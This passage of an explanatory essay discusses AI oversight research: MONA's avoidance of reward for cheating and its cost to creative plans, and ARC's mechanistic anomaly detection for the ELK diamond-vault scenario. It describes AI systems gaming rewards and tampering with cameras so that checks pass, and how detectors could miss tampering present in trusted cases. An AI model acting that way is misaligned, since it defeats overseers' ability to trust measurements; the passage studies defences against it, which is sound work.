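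MONA's program collected less reward only because it missed the reward for cheating, so the experiment does not show how many good plans MONA would lose in other tasks. The loss could be large in research, where people want machines to find things they have not foreseen. An overseer asked to approve AlphaGo's move 37 in advance might well have rejected it, since commentators at first thought it was a mistake.

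People have less need to approve how an AI found a result when they have a sound way to check it. A mathematician, for example, has little reason to reject a checked theorem just because nobody could have endorsed each step of the search. A plan for a power grid is harder to check, so someone choosing one may sensibly give up an occasional brilliant idea to avoid a plan that does well only on the available measurements.

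### Explanations that a machine can check

A check detects only the failures that somebody thought to specify. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his colleagues wrote their report on the vault, has tried to address this without requiring people to understand every plan, by making explanations precise enough for a computer to find and compare.

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the starting point in a 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. When you estimate how often two things happen together, you assume they are unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise. Suppose two cameras in the vault each show the diamond on 90 per cent of nights. If the cameras were unrelated, both would show it on 81 per cent of nights. If both actually show it on 90 per cent, the explanation for the extra nine points is that the cameras are looking at the same diamond.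 This kind of explanation improves the estimate but does not prove it, and someone may later find a reason to revise it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the vault. A computer would look inside the predictor for an explanation of why the cameras agree in ordinary cases. If the predictor's output for a new plan showed the diamond on every camera, the computer would test whether the same explanation applied. It would flag the plan if the cameras agreed for a different reason, such as a false picture in front of each one. Nobody would need to anticipate false pictures or understand the plan.

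The method would need a set of ordinary cases that people can trust. If someone had already tampered with the cameras in those cases, the computer would treat tampering as normal. It could also raise false alarms, for example when the owner installs a new kind of camera. Finding the explanations might take too much work, since the predictor could be far more complicated than anything people have explained. The Center called its description informal and unpolished. Its published experiments have used much smaller models than the leading AI systems that people want to oversee.
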